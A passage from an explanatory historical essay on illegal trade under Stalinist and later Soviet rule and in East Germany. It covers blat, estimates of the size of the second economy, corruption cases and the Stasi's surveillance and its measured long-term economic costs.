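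Harrison had suggested that secrecy might help a dictator by making unauthorised trade harder, since buyers and sellers could not easily verify each other. In the camp files, he found that secrecy obstructed authorised trade instead, and he found no reports of unauthorised trade. Pavlenko's firm provides evidence about unauthorised trade, and it points against Harrison's hypothesis. Pavlenko could claim to be a military engineer because his clients could not easily verify who he was. *Conspiracies Large and Small*, Heinzen's (2025) review of Harrison's and Khlevniuk's books, also describes him as exploiting the secrecy protocols. But one firm can't show that secrecy helped illegal business on balance.

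Harrison's critics mostly dispute other parts of his argument. He thinks a small amount of secrecy makes a state more capable. Åslund (2023), in a review also titled *Secret Leviathan*, doubts this because the Nordic countries have been very open since the eighteenth century and are very well run. The late Stalinist state was so secretive that this disagreement hardly matters here. Fomin (2024), in *The myth of Leviathan*, argues that military threats explain Soviet secrecy better than the leaders' wish to keep power. Pavlenko would have benefited from the secrecy either way, but the motive affects whether such a state would ever relax its rules, because a military threat is more likely to pass than a dictator's fear of losing power.

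### Was the firm typical?

Khlevniuk argues that the firm was typical of the Stalinist shadow economy despite its extraordinary scale. Pavlenko invented almost none of his methods. There was a well-developed market in forged documents. Private craftsmen hid behind membership of official cooperatives, much as the underground factories of later decades hid inside state enterprises. Managers everywhere bartered for supplies, hired workers off the books, paid bribes and adjusted their accounts.

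Nobody has yet found another firm that combined these methods on a similar scale. The court called the case unprecedented since the Civil War. Orav suggests that Pavlenko's patience may have made the firm unusual. He could have made money more easily by reselling state goods at market prices and disappearing, but he took on building work that was not especially profitable and seems to have planned to stay in business. Searches of the leaders' homes found no great valuables, despite press stories of a flat full of antiques.

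So Khlevniuk's account of the methods is well supported. He also predicts that the archives will probably reveal a much larger shadow economy than historians now recognise. This is reasonable, since many of the relevant files are still classified and this firm was discovered because one of its own workers complained, not through a routine check. But a larger shadow economy could consist of thousands of small dealers, without another operation like Pavlenko's.

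### Would linked databases have caught it?

In principle, linked databases would have caught the firm very early. In 1952, investigators established that the unit was fake by asking the ministries whether they had a record of it. If the state bank had been able to search a complete register of military units in 1948, it could have discovered this before opening the first account, without AI or informants.

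But the register would have had to include secret units, or the bank would have flagged those too. The camps' experience suggests that such false alarms would have been common. A clerk who kept seeing genuine secret units fail the check would soon have learned to approve them anyway, and Pavlenko's firm would have looked like another one. Pavlenko might also have bribed someone to add his unit to the register, and false entries remain a problem for AI systems that rely on official data.

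Stalin's state would probably not have built such a register anyway. A ministry that would not give the budget office a count of its prisoners was unlikely to let every bank branch look up military units. A system that returned only "yes" or "no" would have revealed much less, and a less secretive dictatorship might accept it. The secret police could also have kept the register to themselves and run the checks for the bank, which would have preserved secrecy but delayed every new account until the police had checked it.

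Harrison thinks that today's authoritarian states keep less secret than the Soviet Union did, but that they still hide the core of their rulers' power. If he is right, such states may link tax, bank and business records fairly readily while keeping military and security bodies out of the system. A modern Pavlenko would then have good reason to disguise his company as a military unit, as Pavlenko did.

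### Which of the four reasons applied

The firm survived mainly because almost nobody outside Pavlenko's circle knew it was private, even though its roads, lorries and guards were in plain view. D in the deterrence formula was therefore close to zero for the offence of running a private company. Once the authorities discovered the offence, they acted quickly and harshly.

Bribery also helped, mainly by keeping the firm supplied, and it may have made some officials less curious. Padded accounts and bribes were so common that Pavlenko's did not stand out. According to IQ.HSE, many economic crimes also went unpunished because the state focused on fabricating political and espionage cases.

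The firm was useful to the mines and other state bodies that hired it. But there is no sign that any top official knew about it before 1952 and chose to leave it alone, and its usefulness did not save Pavlenko at his trial.

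## The Soviet second economy after Stalin

Pavlenko's company lasted for years because hardly anyone knew it was private. Most illegal business in the decades after Stalin's death in 1953 had no such protection. Millions of people took things home from work, bought meat through a friend or paid a plumber in vodka, and the officials whose job was to stop them knew about it. The state still had a large secret police, and the ordinary police had a branch for economic crime, the OBKhSS. From 1961 the courts could impose the death penalty for large-scale theft of state property.

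### How people made and obtained goods

Part of the second economy was legal. Families could sell food from their private plots at collective farm markets, and doctors, dentists and tutors could take private clients. The National Research Council's *Transforming Post-Communist Political Economies* (1997) describes the collective farm markets as a large part of the second economy. According to Alexeev's *Second Economy*, legal work was often a front for illegal activity. A farmer with a market stall, for example, might sell a sack of grain stolen from the collective farm next to his own potatoes.

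People stole from the state so often partly because it owned nearly everything and guarded it badly. The stolen goods went *na levo*, or "on the side". In *The Little Deal*, Siegelbaum and von Geldern mention the repairman who came after hours with parts that no shop had in stock.

Resale was profitable because the state set many prices too low, so goods ran out. If a shop had ten pairs of boots and fifty people wanted them, the shop assistant who controlled the boots could also sell access to them. Grossman saw this control over scarce goods as a general source of private gain. In *Price adjustment under the table*, Levy (2007) describes from personal experience how sellers in Soviet Georgia illegally adjusted their prices between 1960 and 1971. He thinks this corruption made the economy more efficient, though he acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal.

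Soviet law had a separate offence for almost every step in an underground trade (O'Hearn 1980). A man who stole leather from work committed misappropriation, and if he made it into boots at home without a certificate, he also committed unregistered handicraft. A middleman who passed the boots on to a customer committed commercial mediation, and the customer committed speculation if he resold them at a profit.

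Larger operators produced goods inside state factories, using the state's machines and workers and often its materials, and kept part of the output off the books. They could then sell this output in state shops, next to identical goods that the factory had made for the plan. This hid the business from customers as well as the police, since people who bought an underground shirt thought it was an ordinary Soviet one.

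Many exchanges involved no bribe or illegal price. Blat was the practice of obtaining goods and favours through personal connections, and Ledeneva (1998) wrote the first full study of it. Her published lecture *Economies of favors or corrupt societies* (Baltic Worlds, 2014) distinguishes blat from ordinary friendship by who owns what is given. A woman who gives a friend her own spare coat is being generous, but if she works in a clothes shop and sets aside one of the state's coats for the friend to buy, that is blat. The friend might later get her an appointment with a good doctor. Neither has taken money, and both can see themselves as helping a friend.

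This made blat very hard to police. The coat leaves the shop at the official price, and Ledeneva points out that the outcome looks no different from what the buyer might have got by queueing. An inspector with a complete record of sales would find nothing wrong. To detect the exchange, he would have to know that the two women were friends and connect the coat with a doctor's appointment six months later.

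When someone got a coat through blat, the next person in the queue went without, because blat did not increase the supply of coats. Ledeneva therefore thinks that blat eased shortages for people with connections while helping to perpetuate them for everyone else. The *tolkachi*, or fixers, had the same effect on industry. When a good fixer got steel for one factory, another factory might have to wait.

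### How large it was

The main estimates seem to conflict, but they measure different things.

| Data | What the figure measures | Place and years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley-Duke emigrant survey | Share of urban household income | Russia, late 1970s | About 27% |
| Soviet household budgets | Share of household spending, including home-grown food | USSR, 1969–1990 | 23%, with no rise |
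| Soviet household budgets | Addition to official national product | USSR, 1969–1990 | 6.8% |
| Soviet household budgets, adjusted | Share of GDP, including home-grown food | Russia, 1960–1990 | 17.7%, falling to 9.9% |
| Soviet household budgets, adjusted | Share of GDP, excluding home-grown food | Russia, 1960–1990 | 10.0%, falling to 5.4% |

*The Second Economy in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (Grossman 1985) describes the design of the Berkeley-Duke survey, which Grossman ran with the economist Vladimir Treml. They questioned, nearly always in the United States, 1,007 urban families who had left the Soviet Union. The questions covered each family's last normal year before the prospect of emigration affected its finances, usually in the late 1970s. The interviewers found families through other families (snowball sampling) and worked in several cities so that one circle of friends would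 not dominate. Of the adults sampled, 52 percent were Jewish and 24 percent Armenian. Grossman and Treml sought out more workers and more people of other nationalities, and planned to reweight the answers, but they still called the emigrants far from representative.

Grossman and Treml also asked people to guess the side incomes in 36 occupations. They included librarians because they expected them to make very little on the side. They were surprised by the high guesses for directors of funeral parlours.

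The survey probably missed much of the production hidden inside state factories. Families could report what they had paid a private tailor, but they couldn't identify a shirt as underground if they believed the state had made it. Grossman and Treml warned that this could lead them to underestimate the second economy significantly.

The 23 percent estimate comes from Kim (2003), *Informal economy activities of Soviet households*, and covers the whole country, including the farms. *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics* (Kim and Shida, 2014) explains that this measure includes food that households grew and ate themselves, as well as trade and lending between citizens. Kim's figure therefore counts food that collective farmers grew and ate, while the Berkeley-Duke survey did not cover those farmers. So it is partly luck that the two estimates, 23 and 27 percent, are so close.

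The different denominators explain only part of the gap between Kim's 23 and 6.8 percent. If household spending was about half of national product, 23 percent of household spending would be 11 or 12 percent of national product. The rest presumably arises because some of this activity added nothing to output. When someone resold a state refrigerator, for example, official statisticians had already counted it.

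Shida valued home-grown food at market prices instead of official ones and measured informal activity as a share of Russia's total GDP, including informal activity. The share fell from 17.7 percent in 1960 to 12.5 percent in 1970 and 9.9 percent in 1990, as the network of shops improved and families increasingly bought food instead of growing it. Without home-grown food, the share was 10.0 percent in 1960, 6.1 percent in 1970, 6.9 percent in 1980 and 5.4 percent in 1990.

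Shida treats his figures as a lower bound. Statisticians chose families for the survey through their workplaces, and managers, union members and party members helped run it. The statisticians were supposed to replace 15 to 20 percent of the families every year, but in the Kharkov region a quarter of them stayed in the survey for more than ten years. Some local offices held meetings to reward families for long service, which probably gave the families more reason to keep quiet about stolen petrol.

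Like the emigrant survey, the budget surveys missed underground factory goods, because the families who bought them would have recorded them as purchases from the state. Making these goods still used electricity, which may help explain why electricity use suggests much faster growth in the 1980s than the household budgets do. If underground production was growing, both findings could be roughly right, but nobody has measured it well enough to say.

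All these averages hide large regional differences. Kim and Shida found much more informal activity, relative to output, in Central Asia and the Caucasus than in the Baltic republics.

### The Kyrgyz affair

The state tolerated most small offences, but it sometimes punished large ones very harshly. The best-documented example is a business centred on clothing factories in Frunze (now Bishkek), the capital of Soviet Kyrgyzstan. *Soviet Entrepreneurs in the Late Socialist Shadow Economy* (Heinzen, 2020) reconstructs the case from court, police and party archives. The organisers made clothes in state factories and sold them for their own profit, with help from suppliers, local leaders and the police. The three main trials had more than 80 defendants.

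Official reports on similar businesses describe where the materials came from. Planners allowed a factory a fixed amount of material for each item and were slow to update the allowance when machinery improved. Leather and shoe workshops in Ukraine and Georgia bought new machines, used less leather than the rules assumed and kept the difference. In an invented example, if the allowance for 1,000 dresses was enough for 1,100, the factory could deliver 1,000 and sell the other 100, and its books would still balance. Agents also travelled to Moscow from all over the country and paid bribes for orders of wool and rayon. In 1959 the head of the OBKhSS complained that it was quite easy to mislabel goods.

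Policemen, prosecutors and judges seem to have protected the Frunze business, since they were the main defendants in two of the three trials. The organisers therefore seem to have lowered both A and P in the deterrence formula, because a bribed prosecutor or judge could stop a case that an honest policeman had started.

These two trials were closed to the public and ended with seven death sentences. The newspapers never mentioned them. All the death sentences in the affair were retroactive, since the law did not allow them when the defendants committed their crimes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, introduced the death penalty for serious theft of state property and for bribery in 1961 and 1962. Heinzen argues that the scale and success of operations like this one were a significant reason for the change.

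Historians disagree about whether the campaign targeted Jews. Evgenia Evelson, a former Soviet defence lawyer, counted the names in newspaper reports of death sentences for economic crimes and argued that Jews were heavily overrepresented. Heinzen points out that the newspapers nearly always left out convicted policemen and senior party members, very few of whom were Jewish. In the closed Kyrgyz trials, only one of the seven condemned to death was Jewish. The historian Gennady Kostyrchenko accepts that the campaign fell disproportionately on Jews, but he does not think antisemitism was the main motive. In his view, Khrushchev feared that corruption would destroy popular faith in the party and delay communism.

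It is hard to know whether the executions deterred anyone. Shida's figures for informal trade in Russia fell during the 1960s, but they were based on household budgets, which could not reveal hidden factories, the main target of the new laws. The death penalty did not eliminate Georgia's underground factories, which Sampson (1987) still discussed as one of the four most prevalent forms of the second economy.

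### When corruption helped to meet the plan

Factory managers broke the law for their employers as well as for themselves. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) calls corruption "loyal" if the manager uses the proceeds to meet the plan and "disloyal" if he pockets them.

A factory's target was usually a sum of rubles at fixed prices. In a slightly simplified version of Harrison and Kim's model, the manager met it if

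q × (p / p₀) = q*

Here q is real output, q* is the target, p₀ is the official base price and p is the price the factory achieved, including any increases disguised as quality improvements. If the target was 1,000 units and the manager had disguised a 10 percent price rise, he needed to make only 909. Such tricks were common. If the CIA's estimates of real output are right, they account for about half of the growth in machinery that Soviet statisticians reported between 1951 and 1987.

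The manager could also turn to corruption, charging a customer more than the official price and using the extra cash to buy building materials, electrical parts or furniture intended for ordinary shoppers. Harrison and Kim call this siphoning. If the extra supplies allowed the factory to make 950 units instead of 909, the manager could meet the same target with a disguised price rise of only about 5 percent. The planners got more real goods and less false accounting, so they had good reason to ignore how he had done it.

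Shoppers fared worse, since the factory was buying goods meant for them. The planners could lose their benefit too. If customers had few alternatives, a manager who siphoned regularly might collect more in bribes by producing less.

Harrison and Kim report that siphoning took an average of 21 percent of state retail sales between 1969 and 1990, which is probably too high. They measured it as the gap between what state shops sold and what families in the budget surveys said they had bought. The gap for tobacco in 1980 was 44 percent, but factories had no obvious use for nearly half of the country's cigarettes. Managers may have given some away as gifts, but families more likely understated how much they smoked. The estimates for other goods could contain similar errors, especially if people did not report things they bought to resell.

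The model may also explain what happened to corruption in the 1970s. When targets were demanding, even a greedy manager had to put much of his illegal income back into production. He also needed the cooperation of his workers, who knew what he was doing and could report him. In the mid-1970s, planners set easier targets, hoping managers would use resources more efficiently. Harrison and Kim argue that the easier targets let managers keep more for themselves.

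Their evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Between 1980 and 1989, the siphoned share rose from 10.5 to 25.8 percent for clothing and footwear, which were of little use in production, and fell slightly for cars and furniture. They also found that disguised inflation changed across nine branches of industry roughly as the model predicts. However, they had to classify how easily customers in each branch could go elsewhere, which they call "informed guesswork". The argument that planners benefited from loyal corruption seems stronger than the argument about why loyalty declined.

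The second economy filled some gaps in the plan, but it also seems to have made shortages worse overall. Kim and Shida compared all 15 Soviet republics between 1965 and 1989, measuring shortage by household income relative to the stocks in state shops. They found that informal trade grew when shortages worsened, and that the reverse was also true. This could happen if underground producers took materials from the state and factories preferred to sell where prices were higher. The measure is crude, because a shop full of boots that nobody wants counts as well stocked.

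### The Little Deal

Tolerance may also have had a political purpose. The economist James Millar named this idea in *The Little Deal* (1985). Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, the state offered people secure jobs and rising consumption and overlooked their small illegal dealings, and in return they stayed out of politics. Siegelbaum and von Geldern contrast this with the "Big Deal" under Stalin, which gave status and privileges to a much smaller class of managers.

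Brezhnev's government did much to keep its side of the bargain. The five-year plan for 1971 to 1975 promised a 42 percent increase in retail sales and many more refrigerators, washing machines and televisions, and television ownership rose more than planned. When shops ran short, people could turn to blat or to repairmen who had stolen parts. Sampson similarly argues that the second economy turned dangerous political frustration into consumerism and petty corruption, though he thinks it damaged the system in the long run.

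The Little Deal was a tacit understanding that historians infer from how the two sides behaved. A family with a new television and a reliable source of meat plausibly had less reason to protest. But living standards were rising anyway and the KGB was still arresting dissidents, so it is hard to say how much of the lack of protest came from tolerating illegal trade. Tolerance also produced no obvious boom in that trade. In Shida's figures, the informal share of Russia's GDP, excluding home-grown food, was lower in both 1970 and 1980 than in 1960, so Brezhnev seems mostly to have tolerated habits that people already had.

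### Selective enforcement

All of this remained illegal, and the records of one common offence show how officials chose whom to punish.

Managers often reported goods they had not produced. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) studied 88 proven cases of this that the Communist Party's central investigators handled between 1943 and 1962. In the last days of December 1960, for example, city leaders in Chelyabinsk certified 36 apartment blocks as finished. The buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. Residents were furious and a newspaper had reported on the affair, but the local party defended the people responsible. The central investigator recommended that the Central Committee discuss the matter.

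The party knew about false accounting, but Harrison found that it usually dealt with offenders through reprimands rather than the courts. Superiors often could not tell whether a manager had lied to help his factory or himself, and they did not want to lose a capable man for breaking rules that everyone broke. Many superiors had also shared the credit for his success. Workers who reported their bosses commonly suffered retaliation.

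Political connections seem to have helped people avoid court. In a sample of court cases from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, only nine of the 164 accused were local party or government officials, compared with 85 of 454 in the party's own investigations. The samples cover different years and kinds of case, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests officials were much more likely to face a party inquiry than a trial.

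Officials also used evidence that they did not take to court. Compromising material, or *kompromat*, gave a superior a hold over a subordinate. Superiors were often willing to promote people whose secrets they knew, because those people were easier to control.

Selective enforcement changes what the law deters. Consider a hypothetical manager who makes 100 from an illegal deal and would lose 1,000 if punished. If his chance of punishment is normally 1 percent, the expected penalty is only 10, so he goes ahead. But if that chance rises to 90 percent once he quarrels with the local party secretary, the expected penalty becomes 900. He will keep making deals and be careful not to quarrel with the secretary. A law enforced this way can make people obedient to officials even if it hardly reduces illegal trade.

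Ledeneva describes a similar approach to people who left work to stand in queues. The authorities could not stop this, because shopping took hours and public anger was a worse problem than absenteeism. They occasionally raided the queues instead, sometimes to punish the officials in charge of the area.

### Why the second economy survived

The state tolerated much of the second economy mainly because it was useful and involved so many people. Factories used illegal supplies to meet their targets, households bought illegally what the shops lacked, and officials gained leverage over almost everyone. Although the state could condemn seven people in Frunze, too many others had taken something home from work for it to imprison them all.

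These two reasons are hard to separate, because leaders who could not stop a practice may have decided that it was useful, or at least stopped talking about it. Khrushchev's campaign suggests that they wanted to destroy the large private businesses. Their leniency towards managers is better evidence that they found some illegal trade useful, because there were far fewer managers than shoppers and the party could have replaced them. With cheaper policing, the state could have caught many more people who stole from work, but catching every manager who bought supplies illegally would have made its own plan harder to meet.

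Larger businesses, such as the one in Frunze, had to keep paying bribes for protection as long as they operated. Bribery mattered less for an ordinary family because the police rarely took an interest in its small offences. Underground factories and blat relied on concealment, since the factories' goods looked like the state's own and blat left no suspicious record. Officials knew that both existed, but they often could not have identified a particular shirt or favour as illegal.

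## East Germany and the Stasi

East Germany had many more secret police per person than the Soviet Union, which might have made it better at picking out illegal trades. Figures in Jacob and Tyrell's *The Legacy of Surveillance* (2010) work out at one full-time employee of the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, for every 183 people, compared with one KGB employee for every 583. East Germans still bartered, bought under the counter and dealt in foreign money, and the Stasi reported on a good deal of it.

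### The watchers

In 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the federal agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification. The informants were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, friends and neighbours. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) write in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* that Stasi officers chose the informants, generally turned volunteers away and very rarely had to force anyone. Some informed out of conviction, others for personal benefits such as help with their careers. The Stasi also opened letters, tapped telephones and secretly searched flats.

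The number of informants depends on who counts as one. Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, divides the 189,000 into about 173,000 who worked for the domestic departments, about 15,000 who worked for foreign intelligence, and a few others. Within the domestic group, according to Jacob and Tyrell, some 30,000 provided flats, addresses or telephones for secret contacts, and another 33,000 were "social informers". The social informers' loyalty to the regime was public knowledge, and according to Lichter and colleagues, they usually did no spying.

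| Who counts as an informant | Number, 1988–89 | Ratio to population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the Stasi's lists | 189,000 | 1 in 88 |
| Domestic departments only | 173,081 | 1 in 96 |
| The same, without social informers | 139,727 | 1 in 119 |
| The same, without providers of flats and addresses | 109,281 | 1 in 153 |

Even the lowest count of informants is very high, but popular accounts have exaggerated how common they were. Jacob and Tyrell repeat a claim that one could reasonably assume any dinner for ten included an informant, but they also report that about one adult in 50 worked for the Stasi in some way. At that rate, the chance of at least one among ten randomly chosen guests is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The chance must have been much higher at a dinner of dissidents, because the Stasi directed its informants at them. The exaggeration may have deterred some traders who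 believed it.

The ministry also carried out about 400,000 vetting investigations in 1987, nearly twice as many as in 1981. This figure comes from the historian Walter Süß's volume of *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook on the ministry. Officers destroyed many of the files in 1989, and about 16,000 sacks of torn paper had still not been reconstructed in 2005.

Main Department XVIII (Hauptabteilung XVIII) watched the economy. By 1989 it had 646 staff in Berlin. Including its district branches, it had 1,623 staff and about 11,000 informants, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Those informants were only about 6 percent of the Stasi's domestic informants. The department looked for sabotage, protected state property and vetted managers, so it mostly watched factories and ministries rather than shoppers. When it reviewed the industrial accidents and fires it had investigated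 in 1986 and 1987, it found arson in 12 percent of cases and a political motive in none.

### What people traded

Erich Honecker, who led East Germany from 1971 to 1989, offered its people something like Brezhnev's Little Deal. The handbook describes the arrangement as political docility in exchange for rising prosperity. The state supplied enough basic food and children's clothing but could not supply enough good meat, fruit, washing machines or televisions. Shop assistants kept the scarcest goods under the counter for favoured customers, and East Germans called them *Bückware*, or "bend-down goods", because the assistant had to bend down to fetch them.

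Cars were scarcer still. Hager (2019) reports in *Das Automobil im real existierenden Sozialismus ostdeutscher Prägung* that the wait for a new car eventually reached 18 years. One family that picked up its Wartburg in February 1989 had waited fifteen and a half years, then another four hours at the dealer's. The angry letter that followed, about the car's many defects, appears in German History in Documents and Images as *Erfahrungen eines DDR-Bürgers beim Kauf eines neuen Wartburgs (14. April 1989)*.

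Buyers could wait fifteen years for a new car, so used cars sold for up to twice the price of new ones. If a new car cost 10,000 marks and a used one sold for 20,000, the buyer paid an extra 10,000 marks to avoid the queue, and the seller made 10,000 marks for having joined it years before. The low official price created this profit, so the state gave people a reason to break a law that its police had to enforce. A higher official price would have removed most of the profit, but it would also have angered people who had waited years to pay the lower one.

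The offence was hard to prove because buyer and seller could write a legal price into the contract and pay the rest in cash, and neither had reason to complain.

Spare parts and garage appointments were also scarce, so many owners learned to repair their own cars and bartered for parts. Plumbers, electricians and mechanics did private jobs in the evenings and at weekends, with or without permission. A mechanic might trade a spare exhaust pipe to a tiler for a new bathroom floor, an exchange that resembled Soviet blat.

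All of this was easy to see without informants. On 6 June 1989 the Stasi sent a strictly confidential report to the office of Egon Krenz, Honecker's deputy. According to the report, people were complaining that goods and services which had been normal a few years earlier were now available only through "good connections" or in exchange for other scarce goods.

### West marks and the state's own shops

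East Germans could buy many of these things without a wait if they had West German marks, which they got mainly from relatives and visitors. Wagner (2005), in *Die Auswirkungen der Parallelwährung D-Mark auf die Stimmung in der Bevölkerung*, cites an estimate that West marks made up 62 percent of all the cash in East Germany in 1988. The estimate counts each West mark as 4.5 East marks to reflect what it could buy. Counted one for one, the share falls to about 27 percent. Both figures are high for a foreign currency, but they measure money that people held, which could have gone unspent for years, and not money that they spent illegally.

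Much of the spending was legal. From 1974 East Germans could own Western money and spend it at Intershop, a chain of state-run shops. The state also ran Genex, a gift service that let people in the West order goods for relatives in the East and pay in West marks. The economic historian André Steiner, whom Wagner quotes, writes that the state promoted the West mark's growing role through these two businesses rather than just tolerating it.

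This was embarrassing for a socialist government, since access to good coffee or a car now depended partly on having relatives in West Germany. Wagner found boxes of letters to Honecker and the trade ministry complaining that Intershop had created a two-class society. Other writers objected to paying West marks to repair Intershop goods when the repairs cost the state only East marks. Such letters were fairly rare in the early 1970s and became more aggressive from about 1985.

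A secretive trading organisation called Kommerzielle Koordinierung, or KoKo, handled much of the hard-currency business. Its head, Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, was also a Stasi colonel. *Überseehafen Rostock*, a draft dissertation chapter by Blusiewicz, describes an organisation that would sell almost anything for Western money. KoKo supplied weapons to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War and exported antiques from East German museums. It also took in Western rubbish, which earned a gross profit of 1.2 billion West marks between 1975 and 1989.

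The state could watch small sums closely when it wanted the money, as it did in KoKo's luxury hotels. Waiters had to enter every tip in a register as soon as they received it, and inspectors searched their pockets, sometimes finding as little as 4 West marks. Even so, some inspectors took a share of the tips. At the Palasthotel in East Berlin, the embezzlement grew so large that Schalck wrote an angry letter to the prosecutor general in 1987.

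Blusiewicz argues that the state crowded out the black marketeers its ideology had committed it to eliminating. This is plausible for some goods, because someone with 50 West marks could go to an Intershop instead of a smuggler. But the shops also gave people without Western relatives a reason to want West marks, which they might buy illegally or demand as payment for private work, so the illegal trade in West marks may have grown.

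### What the Stasi recorded and left alone

The Stasi had a unit, VII/13, that dealt with smuggling and speculation. Archivportal-D's *Schmuggel- und Spekulationsstraftaten* lists one of its files, which contains informants' reports on both, along with papers on stamp auctions, coin dealing, a horse market at Havelberg and the smuggling of caviar and icons to West Berlin. An informant code-named "Rainer" reported on the restaurants of Alexanderplatz, in the centre of East Berlin. The catalogue entry shows that the Stasi took an interest in quite small markets, but not how many of the traders ended up in court.

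KoKo's goods were exempt from the ordinary customs checks, in which officers could confiscate undeclared goods from tourists. The exemption covered legal Genex gifts as well as Western technology that other governments had banned from export. Blusiewicz writes that KoKo's imports and exports were often beyond even the Stasi's reach.

Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, suppressed one of the Stasi's most important findings. Around 1980, Main Department XVIII prepared a critical review of the economy for the coming party congress. The official who led the work later said it took his group a week to see that the economy was collapsing. The group concluded that foreign debt was out of control and named Schalck and Günter Mittag, the party's economic chief, as mainly responsible. Both were close to Honecker. Mielke thought Honecker would gladly remove him from the Politburo, the party's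 ruling committee, and did not dare start a fight. The material was destroyed, and the officials who wrote it got a severe reprimand.

After that, the department often behaved more like the Soviet *tolkach* than like a police force. When factory managers could not get spare parts or new equipment, Stasi officers sometimes pressed for them through their own channels, but ran into the same shortages. According to an insider's account in *Zwie-Gespräch* (1995), from the early 1980s the department's staff spent most of their time on economic problems, not on hunting enemies. Former officers have an obvious motive to remember it that way, but the handbook's evidence on spare parts lends the account some support.

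Mielke admitted that the ministry could not do everything. In a speech in May 1981, he told his officers to watch for corruption, personal enrichment, false reporting and a long list of other failings, but he also said they could no longer do other agencies' work.

The evidence is weaker for the man who sold his Trabant at twice the list price. The Stasi clearly knew that such sales happened, but it may have decided to ignore them or left them to the ordinary police. The June 1989 report, at least as Hager quotes it, describes barter and connections as causes of public discontent, not as offences to prosecute.

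Reports like that one may misrepresent how much discontent there was. Wagner notes that Stasi officers writing for senior leaders usually began with praise for the party and left the problems until the end, to avoid annoying the reader. That habit would make discontent look smaller than it was. Local offices also wanted to prove that they were indispensable, which might have led them to exaggerate it.

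### What the informants cost

Surveillance harmed East Germany beyond the expense of the Stasi's wages. People who stop trusting strangers may also be slower to start businesses or work together, and the damage could outlast the secret police. Two groups of economists have tried to measure this damage by comparing places that had more informants with places that had fewer.

Jacob and Tyrell compared local areas within East Germany. In areas with 2.73 more informants per thousand people, turnout in later elections was 0.6 percentage points lower and people donated half as many organs after death. They suggest surveillance might explain about 7 percent of the gap in income per head between East and West Germany, and 26 percent of the gap in unemployment. But the Stasi did not place informants at random, and it may have sent more of them to areas that were already poorer or more discontented.

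Lichter and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany was highly centralised and its districts had no power to make laws, so these counties could have the same laws and similar economies. They could still have very different numbers of informants, because each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more than others.

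One county might still have had more informants because it had a troublesome church group or an important factory. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects the number of informants but should have no other connection with the outcome. Each county's instrument was the average informant density in the *other* counties of its district. That average would rise under a zealous district chief but not because of a church group in the county itself. The researchers then estimated the effects using only the part of each county's density that this average predicted.

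The data on individuals came from a survey that began in East Germany in June 1990. People were grouped by the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell, so those who later moved west stayed in the comparison. On average, 0.38 percent of a county's population were active Stasi informants in the 1980s, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties.

An increase of one standard deviation, or about 14 more informants per 10,000 people, had these estimated effects:

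| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Readiness to repay bad treatment in kind | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People from more heavily watched counties were also less likely to become self-employed and took less interest in politics. The effects on trust and participation appeared before the economic ones, as we would expect if distrust caused some of the economic damage. Lower educational attainment seems to have been one of the main links.

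The design depends on nothing else important changing at the district border. The researchers controlled for many differences, including the strength of the 1953 uprising and voting in 1933. They also found larger effects where both sides of the border had belonged to the same province before the war, which makes old cultural differences a less likely explanation. But a zealous district office probably also arrested and threatened more people, so the estimates are best read as the effect of more intense Stasi activity in general, not of informants alone.

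Estimating the Stasi's total effect from these results requires assuming that the pattern continues well outside the data, because no county had zero informants. On that assumption, the average county, which was about 2.7 standard deviations above zero informants, would have lost roughly 230 euros a month per person. IZA, the institute that published the study's first version, makes the same assumption when it reports that abolishing all spying would have raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points.

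Neither study measured illegal trade, so they provide little evidence about black markets. In theory, informants could either reduce or increase such trade. A man who distrusts strangers will hesitate to buy West marks from one, but he may rely more heavily on his brother-in-law for spare parts. Jacob and Tyrell observe that personal connections were essential in East Germany but were confined to close friends and family. Surveillance may therefore have changed whom people traded with more than how much they traded. The comparison between counties cannot show whether this happened or, since every county had informants, what trade would have been like without them.

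### What the Stasi knew in 1989

The Stasi had known for years that the state was close to bankruptcy. In March 1982 an informant told its Main Department XVIII that Herta König, a deputy finance minister, wanted East Germany to declare in May that it could not pay its Western creditors. She also thought the country would have to export about a quarter of its current meat supply for cash. West German loans later helped the country avoid default, but the underlying problem remained.

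By June 1989, Stasi analysts were warning that shortages were damaging belief in socialism itself. They wrote that many people judged the government's economic policy by whether it could solve the car problem, and that many openly doubted it could.

The Stasi was also well informed about emigration. More than 100,000 people applied to move to West Germany in the first half of the year, according to the Stasi-Mediathek photo page *Sichergestellte Fahrzeuge von über Ungarn und die CSSR geflüchteten DDR-Bürgern*, which shows cars that refugees left behind. Hungary had begun to dismantle its border defences in May. People who had waited years for a car abandoned it near the border and walked across, and the Stasi had to bring the cars back to East Germany.

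On 5 September the Politburo finally began to discuss why people were leaving. Mielke promised to report the causes within a few days. Mittag, who was chairing the meeting while Honecker was ill, postponed this indefinitely. The report, dated 9 September, listed restrictions on travel, shortages, worn-out factories, high-handed managers and propaganda that nobody believed. According to the report, most of those who wanted to leave were not hostile to the state, and many had been active in public life. More than 41,000 people left illegally that month.

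The Stasi also knew about the protest groups. The department that watched them, Main Department XX, had 461 staff and more than 1,500 informants of its own, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. The Stasi knew in advance that activists planned to monitor the count in the local elections of 7 May. Mielke had ordered his officers to hide their countermeasures from outsiders, but this proved impossible in East Berlin because of the many Western journalists there. In Leipzig, which had few, the authorities briefly detained 72 people. The activists still proved that officials had falsified the results.

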